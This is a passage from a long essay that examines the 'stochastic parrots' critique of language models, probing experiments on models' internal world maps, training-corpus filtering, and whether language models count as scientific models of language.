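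The story includes a prediction about behaviour as well as a claim about meaning. The prediction now looks wrong, since today's assistants give sensible answers about catapults and bears. Bender and Koller considered whether a vast amount of text might be enough, but argued that the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and responses, because people always have new things to say. This applies only to a system that looks up its answers, like Block's machine, and the recent proofs of open problems are good evidence that models do more.

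The claim about meaning could still be correct, because it is compatible with the octopus giving a perfect answer without understanding it. Bender and Koller reason similarly about translation programs that learn from separate texts in two languages, with no translations to compare. They write that if these programs became as accurate as ordinary ones, this would seem to contradict their conclusion, but they suggest it might instead show that accurate translation does not require understanding. Someone who always chooses the second explanation can accept any level of performance without giving up the claim, so the claim has to be judged on its definition of meaning and on what is inside the models.

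Their conclusion was also milder than its reputation suggests. They thought BERT had probably learned something about meaning, an incomplete "reflection" of it that could be useful in practice.

### How the parrot came to stand for copying

In everyday speech, a parrot is someone who repeats what others have said, and many people have understood "stochastic parrots" that way. In an essay on Wellesley College's computer science site, Mawhorter credits Bender and colleagues with the metaphor but describes a parrot that draws on "billions of memorized conversations". Critics have read the metaphor the same way. *My case against Stochastic Parrots* objects that language models are not parrots because they can clearly produce text that does not just reproduce a combination of their inputs.

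Copying and meaning are independent. A tourist who reads "Where is the station?" aloud from a phrasebook copies every word but still wants to find the station. A program that draws words at random may write a new sentence and mean nothing by it. Measurements of how much text chatbots copy therefore neither support nor refute the 2021 claim, although they are relevant to the popular one.

*Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* concludes that the criticism is refuted on some interpretations and still valid on others, and attributes the confusion to the lack of a clear definition. The phrase has also become a joke about people. In 2022 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted, "I am a stochastic parrot and so r u".

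### What two of the authors wrote in 2026

Margaret Mitchell, who had signed the 2021 paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", returned to the phrase in March 2026. *No, “AI” is not a Stochastic Parrot 🦜* (Mitchell, 2026) applies it to language models, not to everything called AI. A commercial system may combine a language model with a search engine, a calculator and software that runs code. Mitchell also explains that the phrase was meant to name a mistake in reasoning. People associate fluent language with intelligence, so they conclude that language models, which produce fluent language, are intelligent.

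Inferring intelligence from fluency is a mistake, but exposing it doesn't settle whether there is better evidence of intelligence. In a comment on Mitchell's post, *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* objects to the post's further claim that language models lack the internal operations that constitute reasoning. The objection seems right, because a claim about internal operations needs evidence about those operations, and people's tendency to be impressed by fluent text provides none.

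The 2021 paper did mention larger systems, in a footnote about software that steers a model towards certain topics or styles. It denied that such steering amounts to communicative intent, and proposed asking whether the system, or the organisation running it, is accountable for the truth of its output. Accountability is important, but it is an odd test of intent. Someone who writes an anonymous pamphlet has intentions without being accountable to anyone, and a court could hold an airline responsible for its chatbot's promises without deciding that the chatbot meant them.

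Emily Bender's recent writing is more explicit about what language models model. Her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (Bender, 2026) describes them as "modeling the distribution of word forms in text", and says that people misinterpret this as reasoning. Bender had given students a similar definition in a lecture, *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot* (Bender, 2024). The encyclopedia article also says that developers build systems that mimic the way people use language. In Bender's account, then, a language model models the forms found in text and mimics people who use those forms to communicate.

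The article compares today's chatbots with ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966. ELIZA followed simple rules, such as turning "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" While using the program, Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that the conversation would be private. The episode is strong evidence that people will imagine a mind behind very simple text processing. But people interpret text by human authors in the same way, and that text does have a mind behind it. The habit therefore cannot show whether a particular text has a mind behind it.

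### Systems that learn from more than text

Bender and Koller defined a language model as a system trained only to predict strings, and the 2021 paper adopts a similar definition. *polly wants a better argument* objects that an argument about such systems does not apply to the leading ones, which also learn from images and from rewards, and that extending it to them goes beyond its premises.

Java is the clearest case. Developers now reward models for code that runs correctly, which gives the models the kind of information that the imagined Java model lacked. Bender and Koller partly anticipated this when they noted that shared code includes unit tests, which state what a program should produce from a given input. They agreed that a learner equipped to interpret those tests could conceivably learn what Java means. By their standard, a model trained this way could have learned at least part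 of the meaning of Java.

It is harder to say how far this extends to ordinary English. A system with access to live railway data can report correctly that a train has left. Salvaggio thinks this makes little difference to meaning, because the data reach the model as more text. But a human dispatcher may also learn where the trains are from text on a screen, and we would normally say that the dispatcher's reports are about the trains. Unlike the model, the dispatcher has seen trains, so the comparison shows only that receiving information as text does not by itself prevent reports from having meaning. In *on flocks*, Salvaggio describes "stepping back from the stochastic parrot frame" for agentic systems, which act through software as well as producing text.

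Post-training also makes it harder to defend the claim that generated text is not grounded in any model of the reader's state of mind. Salvaggio finds this the hardest part of the passage to accept, because an entire industry adjusts models to suit an imagined reader. Some direct evidence comes from a 2024 experiment in which Yida Chen and colleagues trained simple probes to read a user's apparent age, gender, education and social class from the internal activity of a Llama 2 chat model, and changed the model's answers by altering that activity. A guess about someone's education is a crude model of a reader and falls well short of a model of what they believe or want, but the experiment suggests that a chat model can at least adjust its answers to a picture of who is reading.

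### Meaning as a word's role among other words

A more basic reply is that meaning doesn't have to link words to things. Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, argue that a concept gets much of its meaning from its relations to other concepts, which philosophers call its conceptual role. For example, nobody can point to a prime number, but someone who knows how primes relate to division, factors and other numbers seems to know what the term means. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds the examples "justice" and "quark", and notes that text is a good source for such relations.

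If meaning is conceptual role, nobody can show that a model lacks meaning just by describing how it was trained. Piantadosi and Hill say researchers must examine how the model's internal states relate to one another. That would invalidate the 2021 paper's inference from what the training data lack to what the model must lack.

Bender and Koller had already responded to this. They said that relations between forms are like a deeper kind of syntax, which a learner could perhaps get from text, but that calling them meaning ignores what language is for. They cited Stevan Harnad's example of someone who knows no Chinese and tries to learn it from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese, where every definition leads only to more Chinese.

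A small example shows what relations can and cannot supply. Suppose the islanders' messages mention that, in a straight line, the lighthouse is three miles from the harbour, the well is four miles from the harbour, and the lighthouse is five miles from the well. Since 3² + 4² = 5², the directions from the harbour to the other two places form a right angle. The octopus could use this to predict messages about the island, although no message had stated it. But a mirror image of the island would have the same distances, so the octopus could not tell from them alone whether someone at the harbour, facing the lighthouse, would find the well to the left or to the right. It also could not learn from the distances what a well is.

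More text would settle some of these questions by relating the places to the sunset, or wells to water, but the octopus has never seen a sunset either. Piantadosi and Hill can accept this, because they claim only that models probably capture important aspects of meaning. Their reply is most convincing for terms such as "prime number" and least convincing for words such as "red". It weakens the blanket claim that models join forms without any reference to meaning. It has little bearing on communicative intent, since a system could have a rich network of concepts without intending to communicate anything.

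### Reference borrowed from other speakers

Another reply accepts that words must be linked to things but denies that each speaker has to make the link. The philosopher Hilary Putnam said he could not tell an elm from a beech. His word "elm" still referred to elms, because he shared it with English speakers who could tell the difference. *Do Language Models' Words Refer?* (Mandelkern and Linzen, 2023) suggests that language models may inherit reference in much the same way. Most people who talk about the Andromeda galaxy have never knowingly seen it. They can refer to it because their use of the name descends from that of astronomers who have. The text in a training corpus has the same kind of history.

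Putnam also imagined an ant whose trail in the sand happens to look like Winston Churchill. The trail is not a picture of Churchill, because the ant has no connection with him. A program that produced "Andromeda" by typing random letters would be like the ant, whereas a language model produces the name because people have written about the galaxy. On this view, even the octopus's "coconut" might refer to coconuts, although the octopus could not pick one out from a pile of fruit.

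Real parrots pose a problem for the reply. A parrot's "cracker" also descends from people who used the word for crackers, yet few philosophers would say that the parrot is referring to crackers. Saul Kripke, whose work on names inspired much of this literature, held that a speaker who picks up a name must intend to use it for the same thing as the person they learned it from. If language models have no intentions, as Bender and colleagues hold, they fail this requirement.

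One reply is that a model's words refer as the words in a library book do, because of the people who wrote them. Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald object that if a user describes an imaginary gadget, a model can make up a name for it and go on using the name correctly, even though no earlier author gave the name its reference. The user's intentions might give the name its reference, but then the reference depends on someone outside the model. Mandelkern and Linzen's reply is a good reason to doubt that reference needs direct contact with things, but it doesn't establish that models refer, because the parrot and the octopus have the right history too.

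In a 2022 survey cited in *Agentic Large Language Models*, about half of language technology researchers agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. The same work reports the computer scientist Ellie Pavlick's view that people should settle the question by studying what models represent, rather than by thought experiments alone.

### A network that learned an Othello board

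Of the passage's claims, experiments can most directly test the claim that there is no model of the world behind the text. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues published a test using Othello, a board game in which players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight grid. When a player traps a line of the opponent's discs between two of their own, the trapped discs change to that player's colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves does not directly state what the board looks like.

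The researchers trained a small transformer on 20 million lists of random legal moves. They did not give it the rules, a picture of a board, or any indication that the tokens stood for squares. It learned to predict legal moves, choosing an illegal one about 0.01 per cent of the time. It could not have done this by memorising games, because the first twelve moves alone can be played in about 1.9 billion ways. When the researchers left out every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, a network trained on the rest still made legal moves in games with that opening.

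Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict the state of each square from the network's internal activity. The better probe misclassified about 1.7 per cent of squares, compared with about 26 per cent for an untrained network. They also changed the activity so that the probe's output for a disc switched to the other colour. Measured against the altered board, the network's predicted legal moves contained an average of 2.68 errors before the change and 0.12 after it.

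At first, only a fairly complex probe could read the board well, which raised the suspicion that the probe might be working out much of the board itself. Later in 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues removed most of that suspicion by showing that a simple linear probe also worked if it looked for "mine" and "theirs" instead of "black" and "white", since the network predicts moves for each player in turn. In 2025, Yifei Yuan and Anders Søgaard trained several other language models on Othello and found that they learned similar features of the board.

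The Othello network is close to being an octopus that worked out part of an island from the messages. It is a counterexample to the assumption that a system trained on strings can represent only strings. However, Othello has a small board and exact rules, and the moves describe the game completely, whereas English text describes the real world partially and often wrongly. There is also evidence from models trained on ordinary text, though it is weaker because it comes from probes alone. In 2023 Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark found that probes could read the approximate latitude and longitude of places from the activity of Llama 2 models, which were trained on text about those places but not on images of maps.

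### Good directions from a bad map

A system can also predict well without an accurate model of the thing it describes. In 2024 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. The models almost always chose legal turns and usually found valid routes. By the usual standard of next-token prediction, they seemed to have an accurate model of the streets.

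Vafa and colleagues used two stricter tests of whether a model had a coherent map. If two routes lead to the same intersection and have the same destination, the model should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different intersections, the model should distinguish between them. The models often failed these tests. The street map that best fitted one model's directions, as reconstructed by the researchers, contained streets that do not exist, some of which would have had to pass over other streets.

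The faults mattered when something unexpected happened. The researchers sometimes replaced the model's chosen turn with a different legal one, as if a road were closed. When each turn had a 1 per cent chance of being replaced, the share of valid routes from a model trained on the shortest routes fell from about 99 per cent to about two thirds. On a journey of 40 turns, the chance of at least one detour is 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33 per cent, so if the journeys were typically about that long, the model hardly ever recovered. A model trained on random journeys did much better, probably because its training data covered more of the streets that efficient drivers avoid.

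The tests gave mixed results for Othello too. A network trained on random games did well, while one trained on championship games did badly, even though it nearly always made legal moves. So whether a network learns a model of its world depends partly on its training data, and one successful experiment doesn't show that every network learns such a model.

In 2025 Vafa and another group of colleagues applied the same suspicion to physics. They trained a transformer on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems, and it predicted the planets' future positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to predict the force on each planet. In Newton's theory, the force between two bodies is proportional to

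m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The formula that best described the transformer's forces was nothing like this, and it changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The transformer had apparently learned patterns that were good enough to continue an orbit without learning the law that produces all of them.

These results make it unsafe to infer an accurate model of the world from good predictions, including a chatbot's fluent and mostly correct answers. Astronomers predicted the planets' positions for centuries without Newton's law, and a city map with imaginary streets may work well until a road is closed. But an inaccurate map is still a map of a kind, so the results do not restore the claim that there is no model of the world behind a language model's text.

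## Whether the thing modelled is a corpus, a variety or a language

The researchers who tested the taxi models could tell that the models' maps were wrong by comparing them with the real streets of Manhattan. It is harder to say what a language model should be compared with. Different writers have chosen the training corpus, a variety such as written British English, the shared conventions of a community, the grammar in a speaker's head, and everything that people say and write.

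An invented case shows how much the choice matters. Suppose engineers collect every issue a London newspaper printed in the 1990s, set aside one issue in ten, and train a base model on the rest. The model then predicts the issues they set aside almost as well as those it was trained on.

### The training corpus

Veres (2021), in *Large Language Models are not Models of Natural Language*, proposes calling these systems "corpus models". Data are "their only resource for learning", and their performance on language tasks depends heavily on how diverse those data are. Veres concludes that they model the characteristics of a corpus rather than language itself, and adds that the new name would make their bias less surprising, since what people write can be biased even though a language is not.

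However, a model can depend on a sample and still be a model of something larger. An opinion poll depends entirely on the thousand people who answered it, but it is meant to estimate how the whole electorate will vote. If the pollsters called only landlines, that estimate may be poor, and people will criticise the poll for it even if it described the thousand people perfectly.

Grindrod argues that developers want models to do well on unseen text, but also that they choose designs by testing for more than prediction. BERT originally had two training tasks: filling in masked words and judging whether one sentence had followed another. Researchers found that the sentence task lowered scores on GLUE, a set of tests that includes recognising paraphrases and ungrammatical sentences, and left it out of BERT's successor, RoBERTa.

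The strength of this reply depends on how good the tests are. Nissim gives an example from the Italian version of MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions. In the English original, the question is "What is your hallux?" and the right answer is "big toe". Both terms are "alluce" in Italian, so the translated question contains its own answer. A developer who used such questions to choose between models would learn little about how well the models handle Italian.

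Ladyman and Nefdt deny that data are the only resource, because post-training adds people's judgements and some systems look up information online while they answer. This is true of assistants, but extra sources do not necessarily bring a model closer to the language, and post-training often makes human text harder for a model to predict. Their reply also does not help with a base model like the newspaper model.

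Ladyman and Nefdt also argue that a corpus is a sample of all the language people produce, so a model that predicts text from outside the corpus is to that extent a model of that larger body of language. They compare this with cosmology, where researchers fit statistical models to telescope data to learn about the universe.

The newspaper model does well on the issues the engineers set aside. A stored copy of the training issues could not do this, so the model models something larger than its corpus. But the test does not show how much larger, because all the test issues come from the same newspaper and decade.

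### A variety of language

*The Sociolinguistic Foundations of Language Modeling* (Grieve, Bartl and colleagues, 2024) defines a variety of language as a population of texts, spoken or written, that share some facts about how people produced them. Dialects depend on the speaker's or writer's background, such as region, class or ethnicity. Registers depend on the situation, such as a phone call or a sermon, and periods depend on the date.

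A corpus is a sample of the texts that make up a variety of a language. Even a carelessly collected corpus represents some variety, namely the smallest that includes all its texts. A few emails and conversations from Great Britain represent British English, "just not very well". A language model therefore models the variety its corpus represents, even if its makers didn't choose that variety or don't know what it is.

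The choice has practical effects. Grieve and colleagues point out that a model trained only on American English would be more likely to misunderstand a British user who mentioned the boot of a car. They also describe ChatGPT's dialogue as much less diverse and more artificial than everyday conversation.

Trott, in *What "language" is a language model a model of?*, illustrates the argument with an English corpus that is 60 per cent Wikipedia articles, 20 per cent news and 20 per cent social media posts. Probably nobody reads or writes in those proportions. But a model trained on the mixture need not produce an average of the three styles, because the opening of a text is evidence of which kind it is. Suppose the percentages count texts, and that "I was" begins one Wikipedia article in 10,000, one news article in 1,000 and one post in 100. The shares of the corpus that begin this way are

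Wikipedia: 0.6 × 0.0001 = 0.00006
news: 0.2 × 0.001 = 0.0002
posts: 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.002.

Posts account for about 88 per cent of the total, so a well-fitted model will usually continue "I was" as a post would. One model can model several varieties fairly well, and the mixture of varieties matters most when a prompt gives few clues about which one it belongs to.

For the newspaper model, the obvious variety is that paper's journalism in the 1990s. Calling it a model of British English invites harder tests. Suppose the engineers compare it with a model trained on transcripts of British phone calls, using the same vocabulary and new text of both kinds:

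| Cross-entropy, in bits per word | Newspaper model | Phone-call model |
|---|---|---|
| New newspaper text | 5 | 8 |
| New phone calls | 9 | 6 |

Going by the difference in each row, the newspaper model is three bits per word closer to the newspaper's language and three bits further from the language of phone calls. Which model is better therefore depends on which variety of British English is being modelled.

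The general claim that every model is a model of some variety is almost impossible to refute, because any corpus represents some variety, however badly. Someone could also define a variety so narrowly ("web pages that passed this company's filters in March") that it hardly differs from the corpus. The claim becomes informative when somebody names the variety, because other people can then collect new text from it and measure how well the model fits that text.

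### What quality filters leave out

Developers seldom say which variety of a language they are modelling. They often start with a huge collection of web pages and use a program to discard pages of low "quality", which changes the variety that the corpus represents.

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt the quality filter that OpenAI described for GPT-3. It learned to distinguish Wikipedia, books and web pages popular on Reddit from random web pages by their words and short phrases. The researchers then ran it on 910,000 articles from the student newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Newspapers from larger schools, and from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas, tended to get higher scores.

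Subject and style also affected the scores. An opinion piece entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher on average than one about food, while using words such as "I" or "you" lowered a piece's score by about 5 points. The schools were not a representative sample, since all their newspapers used the same website template. But the scores also did not match ratings of how factual news sources were, so high "quality" here seems to mean mainly resembling edited, formal prose. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that there is "no truly general-purpose corpus".

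Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025), in *Data Caricatures*, searched 12 open corpora for African American Language, a variety that many Black Americans speak and that has its own grammatical rules. In "He be driving", for example, "be" marks something he does habitually. A classifier found the variety in between 0.007 and 0.18 per cent of documents in every corpus except one of educational pages, where the share was even lower.

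A list of banned words caused part of the loss of African American Language from C4, a widely used web corpus. Deas and colleagues found that the list removed about 8 per cent of all documents but 37 per cent of those that a classifier had labelled as African American Language. Of the 16 automatic filters they also tested, 13 were more likely to remove texts in this variety than texts in the English associated with white Americans.

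These counts are rough. When native speakers of African American Language checked a sample from C4, they found none of its features in more than half of the texts, many of which were lists of search terms and musicians' names. Among the texts in filtered C4 that did have such features, they judged 51 per cent unlikely to have been written by a native speaker. Some came from companies' social media accounts. A model trained on C4 would therefore learn African American Language partly from other people's imitations of it.

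Veres argues that filtering training text is inconsistent with the case made for statistical models. Norvig and other defenders of these models say that linguists should study how people actually use language, without first ruling out whatever is ungrammatical. A developer who discards text because it does not read like Wikipedia reintroduces a standard of correctness. This is a good objection to calling the result a model of English as people use it. But the model may still have a target beyond its corpus, because edited English prose is also a variety.

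Translated training data can take a model further from any community's usage. Camoscio, a 2023 model described as Italian, was built from a Llama model trained overwhelmingly on English text. It learned to follow instructions in Italian from examples that GPT-3.5 had translated from English. In one of them, a grammar exercise, GPT-3.5 had translated "subject" as "oggetto", which means "object". Nissim calls the output of such models "nobody's language". Grieve and colleagues would count machine-written text as one more register, since people read and use it. Both descriptions seem fair, but neither makes Camoscio a good model of the Italian that Italians speak.

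### The shared conventions of a community

Chomsky distinguished E-language, or external language, from I-language, the internal system in a speaker's mind. Grindrod thinks that both are worth studying and that language models are suited to E-language, which he understands as a community's shared conventions. English speakers, for instance, use "dog" for dogs and put "the" before the noun. A convention exists only if people follow it, so the best evidence for it is a record of what many people do, such as a large corpus. A model that captures the regularities in the corpus should therefore capture the conventions among them.

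Chomsky objected that languages in this sense are artefacts with arbitrary borders. Some dialects of German are very close to dialects of Dutch, yet their speakers cannot understand speakers of some other German dialects. Grindrod replies that economists can study wages in the North of England even though somebody has to decide where the North begins. He also cites the philosopher Ruth Millikan, who thinks that conventions overlap and cluster in communities without dividing into separate languages. These are good answers, because researchers can still study what lies well inside a vague border.

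A harder problem is that many regularities in text are not conventions of the language. The bigram model of restaurant questions recorded both that "to" often follows "want" and that people in Berkeley liked Chinese food. Grindrod accepts that models learn facts about the world as well as conventions, and says his argument only needs the conventions to be included. But anyone who wants to learn about conventions from a model has to separate them from the other regularities, and the probabilities alone do not show which are which.

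The London newspaper might always print "per cent" as two words because its editor insists on it, and mention London more often than Leeds because its reporters work there. Only the spelling is a convention, and it is the newspaper's convention, since other English speakers write "percent". A model trained on the newspaper could still be a good guide to conventions that the newspaper shares with most English speakers, such as the agreement of verbs with their subjects. It would be almost no help with how Londoners pronounce "bath" or end a phone call.

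### The grammar in a speaker's head

For Chomsky, the proper subject of linguistics is the I-language. He called a speaker's knowledge of it competence. He used performance for what people say, which also depends on their memory, attention and goals. Many linguists would say that English grammar allows "The mouse the cat the dog chased bit died", in which the dog chased the cat and the cat bit the mouse, but hardly anyone could follow it in conversation.

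Language models learn from performance. Treating performance as competence plus noise can recover competence if the errors are random, but not if they are systematic. If a thousand people time a race by hand, with typical errors of 0.2 seconds in either direction, the typical error of their average is only 0.2/√1000, or about 0.006 seconds. But if every stopwatch starts half a second late, the average will be about half a second too short, however many people time the race.

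Dupre (2021) argues in *(What) Can Deep Learning Contribute to Theoretical Linguistics?* that competence and performance differ systematically, so removing noise from performance will not turn it into competence. Grindrod's account of the argument includes the examples "You're going where?" and "Had lunch at Franky's earlier". People say such things all the time, and not by mistake. Yet linguists have reason to treat them as exceptions that speakers learn separately, because a grammar that generated them would be far more complicated. A good model of English text should give the lunch sentence a much higher probability than the mouse sentence, although on this theory the grammar generates only the mouse sentence. Training on a larger corpus would reinforce this ranking.

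Ladyman and Nefdt reply that performance must contain some information about competence, since otherwise most of computational linguistics would be irrelevant to language. A determined follower of Chomsky might accept that consequence. More tellingly, they observe that many linguists reject Dupre's starting point. Construction grammarians, for example, treat a language as a large stock of learned patterns, so they don't have to exclude the lunch sentence from the grammar.

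Dupre argues convincingly against inferring a speaker's grammar from how well a model fits text. But Millière thinks it may be premature to dismiss language models on these grounds, because researchers can also gather evidence by controlling what a model learns from and intervening in its internal activity. In Kabir Ahuja and colleagues' experiment on verb agreement, the training text was consistent with two rules, and the models followed the one based on sentence structure. Such a result can count against the hypothesis that a learner needs an inborn rule of grammar to make that choice, even if the model's grammar differs from a person's.

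Veres warns against the opposite mistake of treating the success of neural networks as evidence that people have no mental grammar. The syntax of the programming language Python is a set of explicit rules. Researchers found that GPT-Neo, an early open model, made syntax errors in only about 3 per cent of its solutions to introductory programming problems, but nobody would conclude from this that Python has no grammar. By the same reasoning, even if the newspaper model predicted new issues as well as any system could, that would not settle how journalists' minds build sentences.

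### Everything that people say and write

Borchmann avoids the gap between texts and minds by following the Polish linguist Witold Mańczak (1924–2016), who defined language as everything that is said and written. On this view, a grammar is linguists' summary of the most frequent patterns. Rare patterns are exceptions, and an error that becomes common enough turns into a new norm. Classical Latin, for example, expressed 18 as "two from twenty" (*duodeviginti*), but this gave way to forms like the Italian *diciotto*, "ten and eight". A model that learns the frequencies in text would then be learning language itself, since there would be no deeper system to learn.

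Mańczak defended this approach with the principle that synthesis validates analysis. Chemists can show that water consists of hydrogen and oxygen by making water from them. He complained that Chomsky's followers had never written a complete grammar of an actual language, so they had nothing comparable to show. Borchmann considers language models the missing synthesis, because they produce fluent text by learning from frequencies.

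The success of language models shows that a system can produce fluent text without a linguist's rules built into it, but not that people speak without such rules, since different mechanisms can produce the same output. The experiments that found grammatical structure inside language models also suggest that a system may have to learn structure in order to predict frequencies well, so the models' success does not clearly support explaining language by frequency rather than structure.

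Mańczak's definition does not address the objection that a language model lacks a speaker's mental grammar. A critic who makes that objection is talking about the I-language and Borchmann about texts, so they can both be right. Borchmann says that claims with no testable consequences for texts or utterances may be valuable psychology but are not linguistics in Mańczak's sense. The definition is a better answer to critics who assume that "language" can only mean a system in the mind, since sociolinguists and corpus linguists have long studied populations of texts, and Grieve and colleagues define language in nearly the same way as Mańczak.

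Even by this definition, existing models fit the target badly, because people never record most of what they say. If a billion English speakers each said 5,000 words a day, they would produce 15 trillion words in three days, about the number of tokens in the training corpus of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Borchmann concedes that training corpora fall far short of the totality and calls the models incomplete in practice, though not flawed in principle. He recommends choosing texts by their circulation and influence. The London newspaper might do well by that standard, but its archive would still be a tiny and lopsided sample of English.

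Like the "true" distribution of a language, the totality has to include sentences that nobody has produced yet. Nobody can collect those sentences. They are an abstraction from the record, of the kind Mańczak had hoped to avoid.

Despite the opposite titles of their papers, Veres and Borchmann agree about what training produces. Borchmann describes a language model as "a direct model of textual corpus", which is close to Veres's proposal. They disagree about whether a sufficiently large and representative body of text would be a language.

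## Whether a language model is a scientific model

A language model that closely fits English text may still not be a scientific model of English. People use a scientific model to draw conclusions about a target, and philosophers of science disagree about what connects a model to one target rather than another.

### Likeness, intention and norms

Ruyant sorts the philosophers' answers by whether they rely on likeness, on the user's intention or on accepted norms of use.

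Philosophers who explain representation by likeness usually add that somebody must make use of the likeness, because likeness alone is not enough to explain why a map represents Lisbon. The map's lines are arranged like Lisbon's streets, but the streets are equally arranged like the lines, and Lisbon does not represent the map. A map with several streets in the wrong place is also still a map of Lisbon, just a bad one.

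If the user's intention determines what a map represents, an inaccurate map of Lisbon still represents Lisbon, because the user means it to. But then a user can never be wrong about what a map represents. On this account, if a visitor uses a map of Lisbon to find the way around Brussels, the map represents Brussels, very inaccurately. Ruyant thinks that it still represents Lisbon and that the visitor is misusing it.

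On the third account, which Ruyant prefers, a model represents whatever it is appropriate to use it to find out about. Its makers, an institution or long practice can set the norm. One example is a pair of equations that ecologists use for predators and prey:

dx/dt = ax − bxy
dy/dt = cxy − dy

Here x is the number of prey, y the number of predators, and a, b, c and d are positive constants. The prey multiply unless predators eat them, and the predators die off unless they find prey. Nothing in the symbols ties them to animals, and Alfred Lotka, one of the equations' two namesakes, first used similar ones for chemical reactions. According to the norm account, the equations represent foxes and rabbits because ecologists accept that use. The account allows for bad maps, because a norm does not guarantee accuracy, and for misused maps, because people can break a norm.

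### What a chatbot represents, according to Ruyant

Ruyant applies each account to language models, starting with likeness. The largest version of GPT-3 has 96 layers, each with 96 attention heads, the parts that let one token affect how the network processes another. Engineers chose those numbers because they worked well, and they match nothing in English. Ruyant accepts that some parts of a network may resemble the grammar of a language, as the probing experiments suggest. But the same network contains facts, such as a mnemonic for the order of the planets, and the habits of a helpful assistant, which post-training added. If the whole network resembles anything, it is a "mixed bag" of all these.

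Ruyant argues that even users who merely intend the network to be like a language would have to say in what respects it is like one. The American army engineers who built a water-filled scale model of San Francisco Bay did not need to know the exact laws of fluid mechanics, because they knew that the flow in the model stood for the flow in the bay. Users of a language model, by contrast, cannot say what its billions of parameters stand for.

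Users can more easily interpret the input and output text. If someone types "Venus is a" and the model continues with "planet", the token "planet" could stand for a kind of astronomical object or for an English word. People who ask a chatbot about Venus presumably want to know about the object. Ruyant considers this a misuse of the model, like taking the map of Lisbon to Brussels, and concludes that the intention account must be wrong because this use would not count as a mistake under it.

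The remaining candidate is norms. Ruyant concludes that each language model represents a class of "appropriate" text, which its makers define first by filtering the training text and then through post-training. People seldom use a chatbot to predict a text that already exists, since they could just read it. They use it to produce a text that nobody has written, such as a conversation with a helpful assistant. Talking to a chatbot is therefore a kind of fiction, in which the program's output guides the user in imagining how such a conversation would go. Fintan Mallory had reached the same conclusion in 2023 by asking what chatbots' words mean.

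A fiction of this kind can become real. Engineers use a mechanical model to imagine a bridge, and then somebody builds it. Similarly, a generated letter becomes real when a person signs and sends it. But Ruyant objects to companies that present the fictional assistant as a real one. He suggests it would be more honest for a medical chatbot to present a fictional human doctor than an "AI doctor". Patients might feel deceived by the fictional human, and he thinks they would be right, because the "AI doctor" deceives them equally.

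### Whether believing a chatbot is misuse

The argument depends heavily on the claim of misuse, for which Ruyant gives three reasons that he admits "may be debatable".

One objection is that tokens are often meaningless fragments. Some models cut "undesired" into "und", "es" and "ired", and no part of the world corresponds to "ired". But letters don't always stand for things either. The "V" in "Venus" stands for no part of the planet, yet astronomers can write sentences about Venus. In the same way, a model's whole answers could be about the world even if many of its tokens don't stand for anything.

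Another reason is that engineers train language models on text rather than data about the world. A program trained on measurements of molecules represents molecules, so by the same reasoning a program trained on text should represent text. However, as the example of the Andromeda galaxy suggests, words learned only from text may still be about the world. Text is also partly a record of the world, and Ruyant agrees that people can draw conclusions about the world through conclusions about language. He deliberately excludes systems that learn from images and speech, so extending his analysis to the leading systems would require further argument.

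The last reason is that the makers call these programs models of language. But they also sell them as assistants that answer questions, and a product's intended use seems better evidence of a norm than its technical name. Ruyant says that vendors may be encouraging misuse, but this is hard to reconcile with an account in which makers and established practice set the norms. He also says that people converse with chatbots playfully or as a means to an end, without taking the conversation seriously. This looks doubtful given how many people ask chatbots for facts and advice.

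Ruyant could reply that norms also have to fit what a model can do. A transport company could not turn maps of Lisbon into maps of Brussels by printing them for visitors to Brussels. This is a better argument, but it makes the question one of reliability. If a visitor to Brussels has three choices at each of ten junctions, the map of Lisbon will give the right route by luck about once in 59,000 attempts. A chatbot that names the capital of France correctly does so because its training text contained the answer many times, and perhaps also because post-training rewarded correct answers. On an obscure question, its answer may be little better than a guess. How reasonable it is to believe a chatbot therefore depends on the question, whereas the map of Lisbon is useless everywhere in Brussels.

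Ruyant also infers that a chatbot's false statements are not defects, since nobody designed it to be accurate about the world. Borchmann similarly says that language models are imperfect tools "because they *only* model language". Ruyant's inference is plausible for a base model, which should reproduce popular mistakes if people often write them, but much less plausible for an assistant whose makers reward it for being right. If they count only correct answers as appropriate, a false answer is not the kind of text the assistant is supposed to represent.

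These objections weaken the charge of misuse more than they weaken the idea of fiction. The meteorologist's invented year of weather is a fiction, but an engineer can still use such years to plan a reservoir. A chatbot's conversation could likewise be fiction and still inform the user about the world.

### Earth-centred astronomy and early thermometers

Ruyant is mainly concerned with everyday use, but grants that researchers might use language models to study language. Ladyman and Nefdt argue that language models used this way are scientific models, and good ones for some aspects of language.

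Scientists accept models that are incomplete and slightly inaccurate. A Newtonian model of Mercury's orbit treats the planet as a point and ignores its magnetic field. It does not explain how gravity acts across empty space, and it gets the orbit slightly wrong, but it is still a model of the orbit. By the same standard, a language model can be partial and idealised, and still be a model of language without explaining what causes people to speak as they do.

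According to Ladyman and Nefdt, a good model captures **modal structure**, a broad term for what could, must or would probably happen, as opposed to what merely did happen. A model can capture more or less of this structure. For example, a list of the dates on which people saw Venus in the evening sky only records what they saw. Someone who notices that the pattern repeats about every eight years can predict where Venus will be long after the list ends. That regularity is a small piece of modal structure, although it includes nothing about causes.

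Earth-centred astronomy described planets as moving on circles whose centres moved on other circles. The best versions accurately predicted positions in the sky, although the Earth is not at the centre and the circles do not exist. Kepler's Sun-centred model also implies that Venus shows a full set of phases, like the Moon, because its orbit lies inside the Earth's. Newton's theory adds the force that keeps the planets in their orbits.

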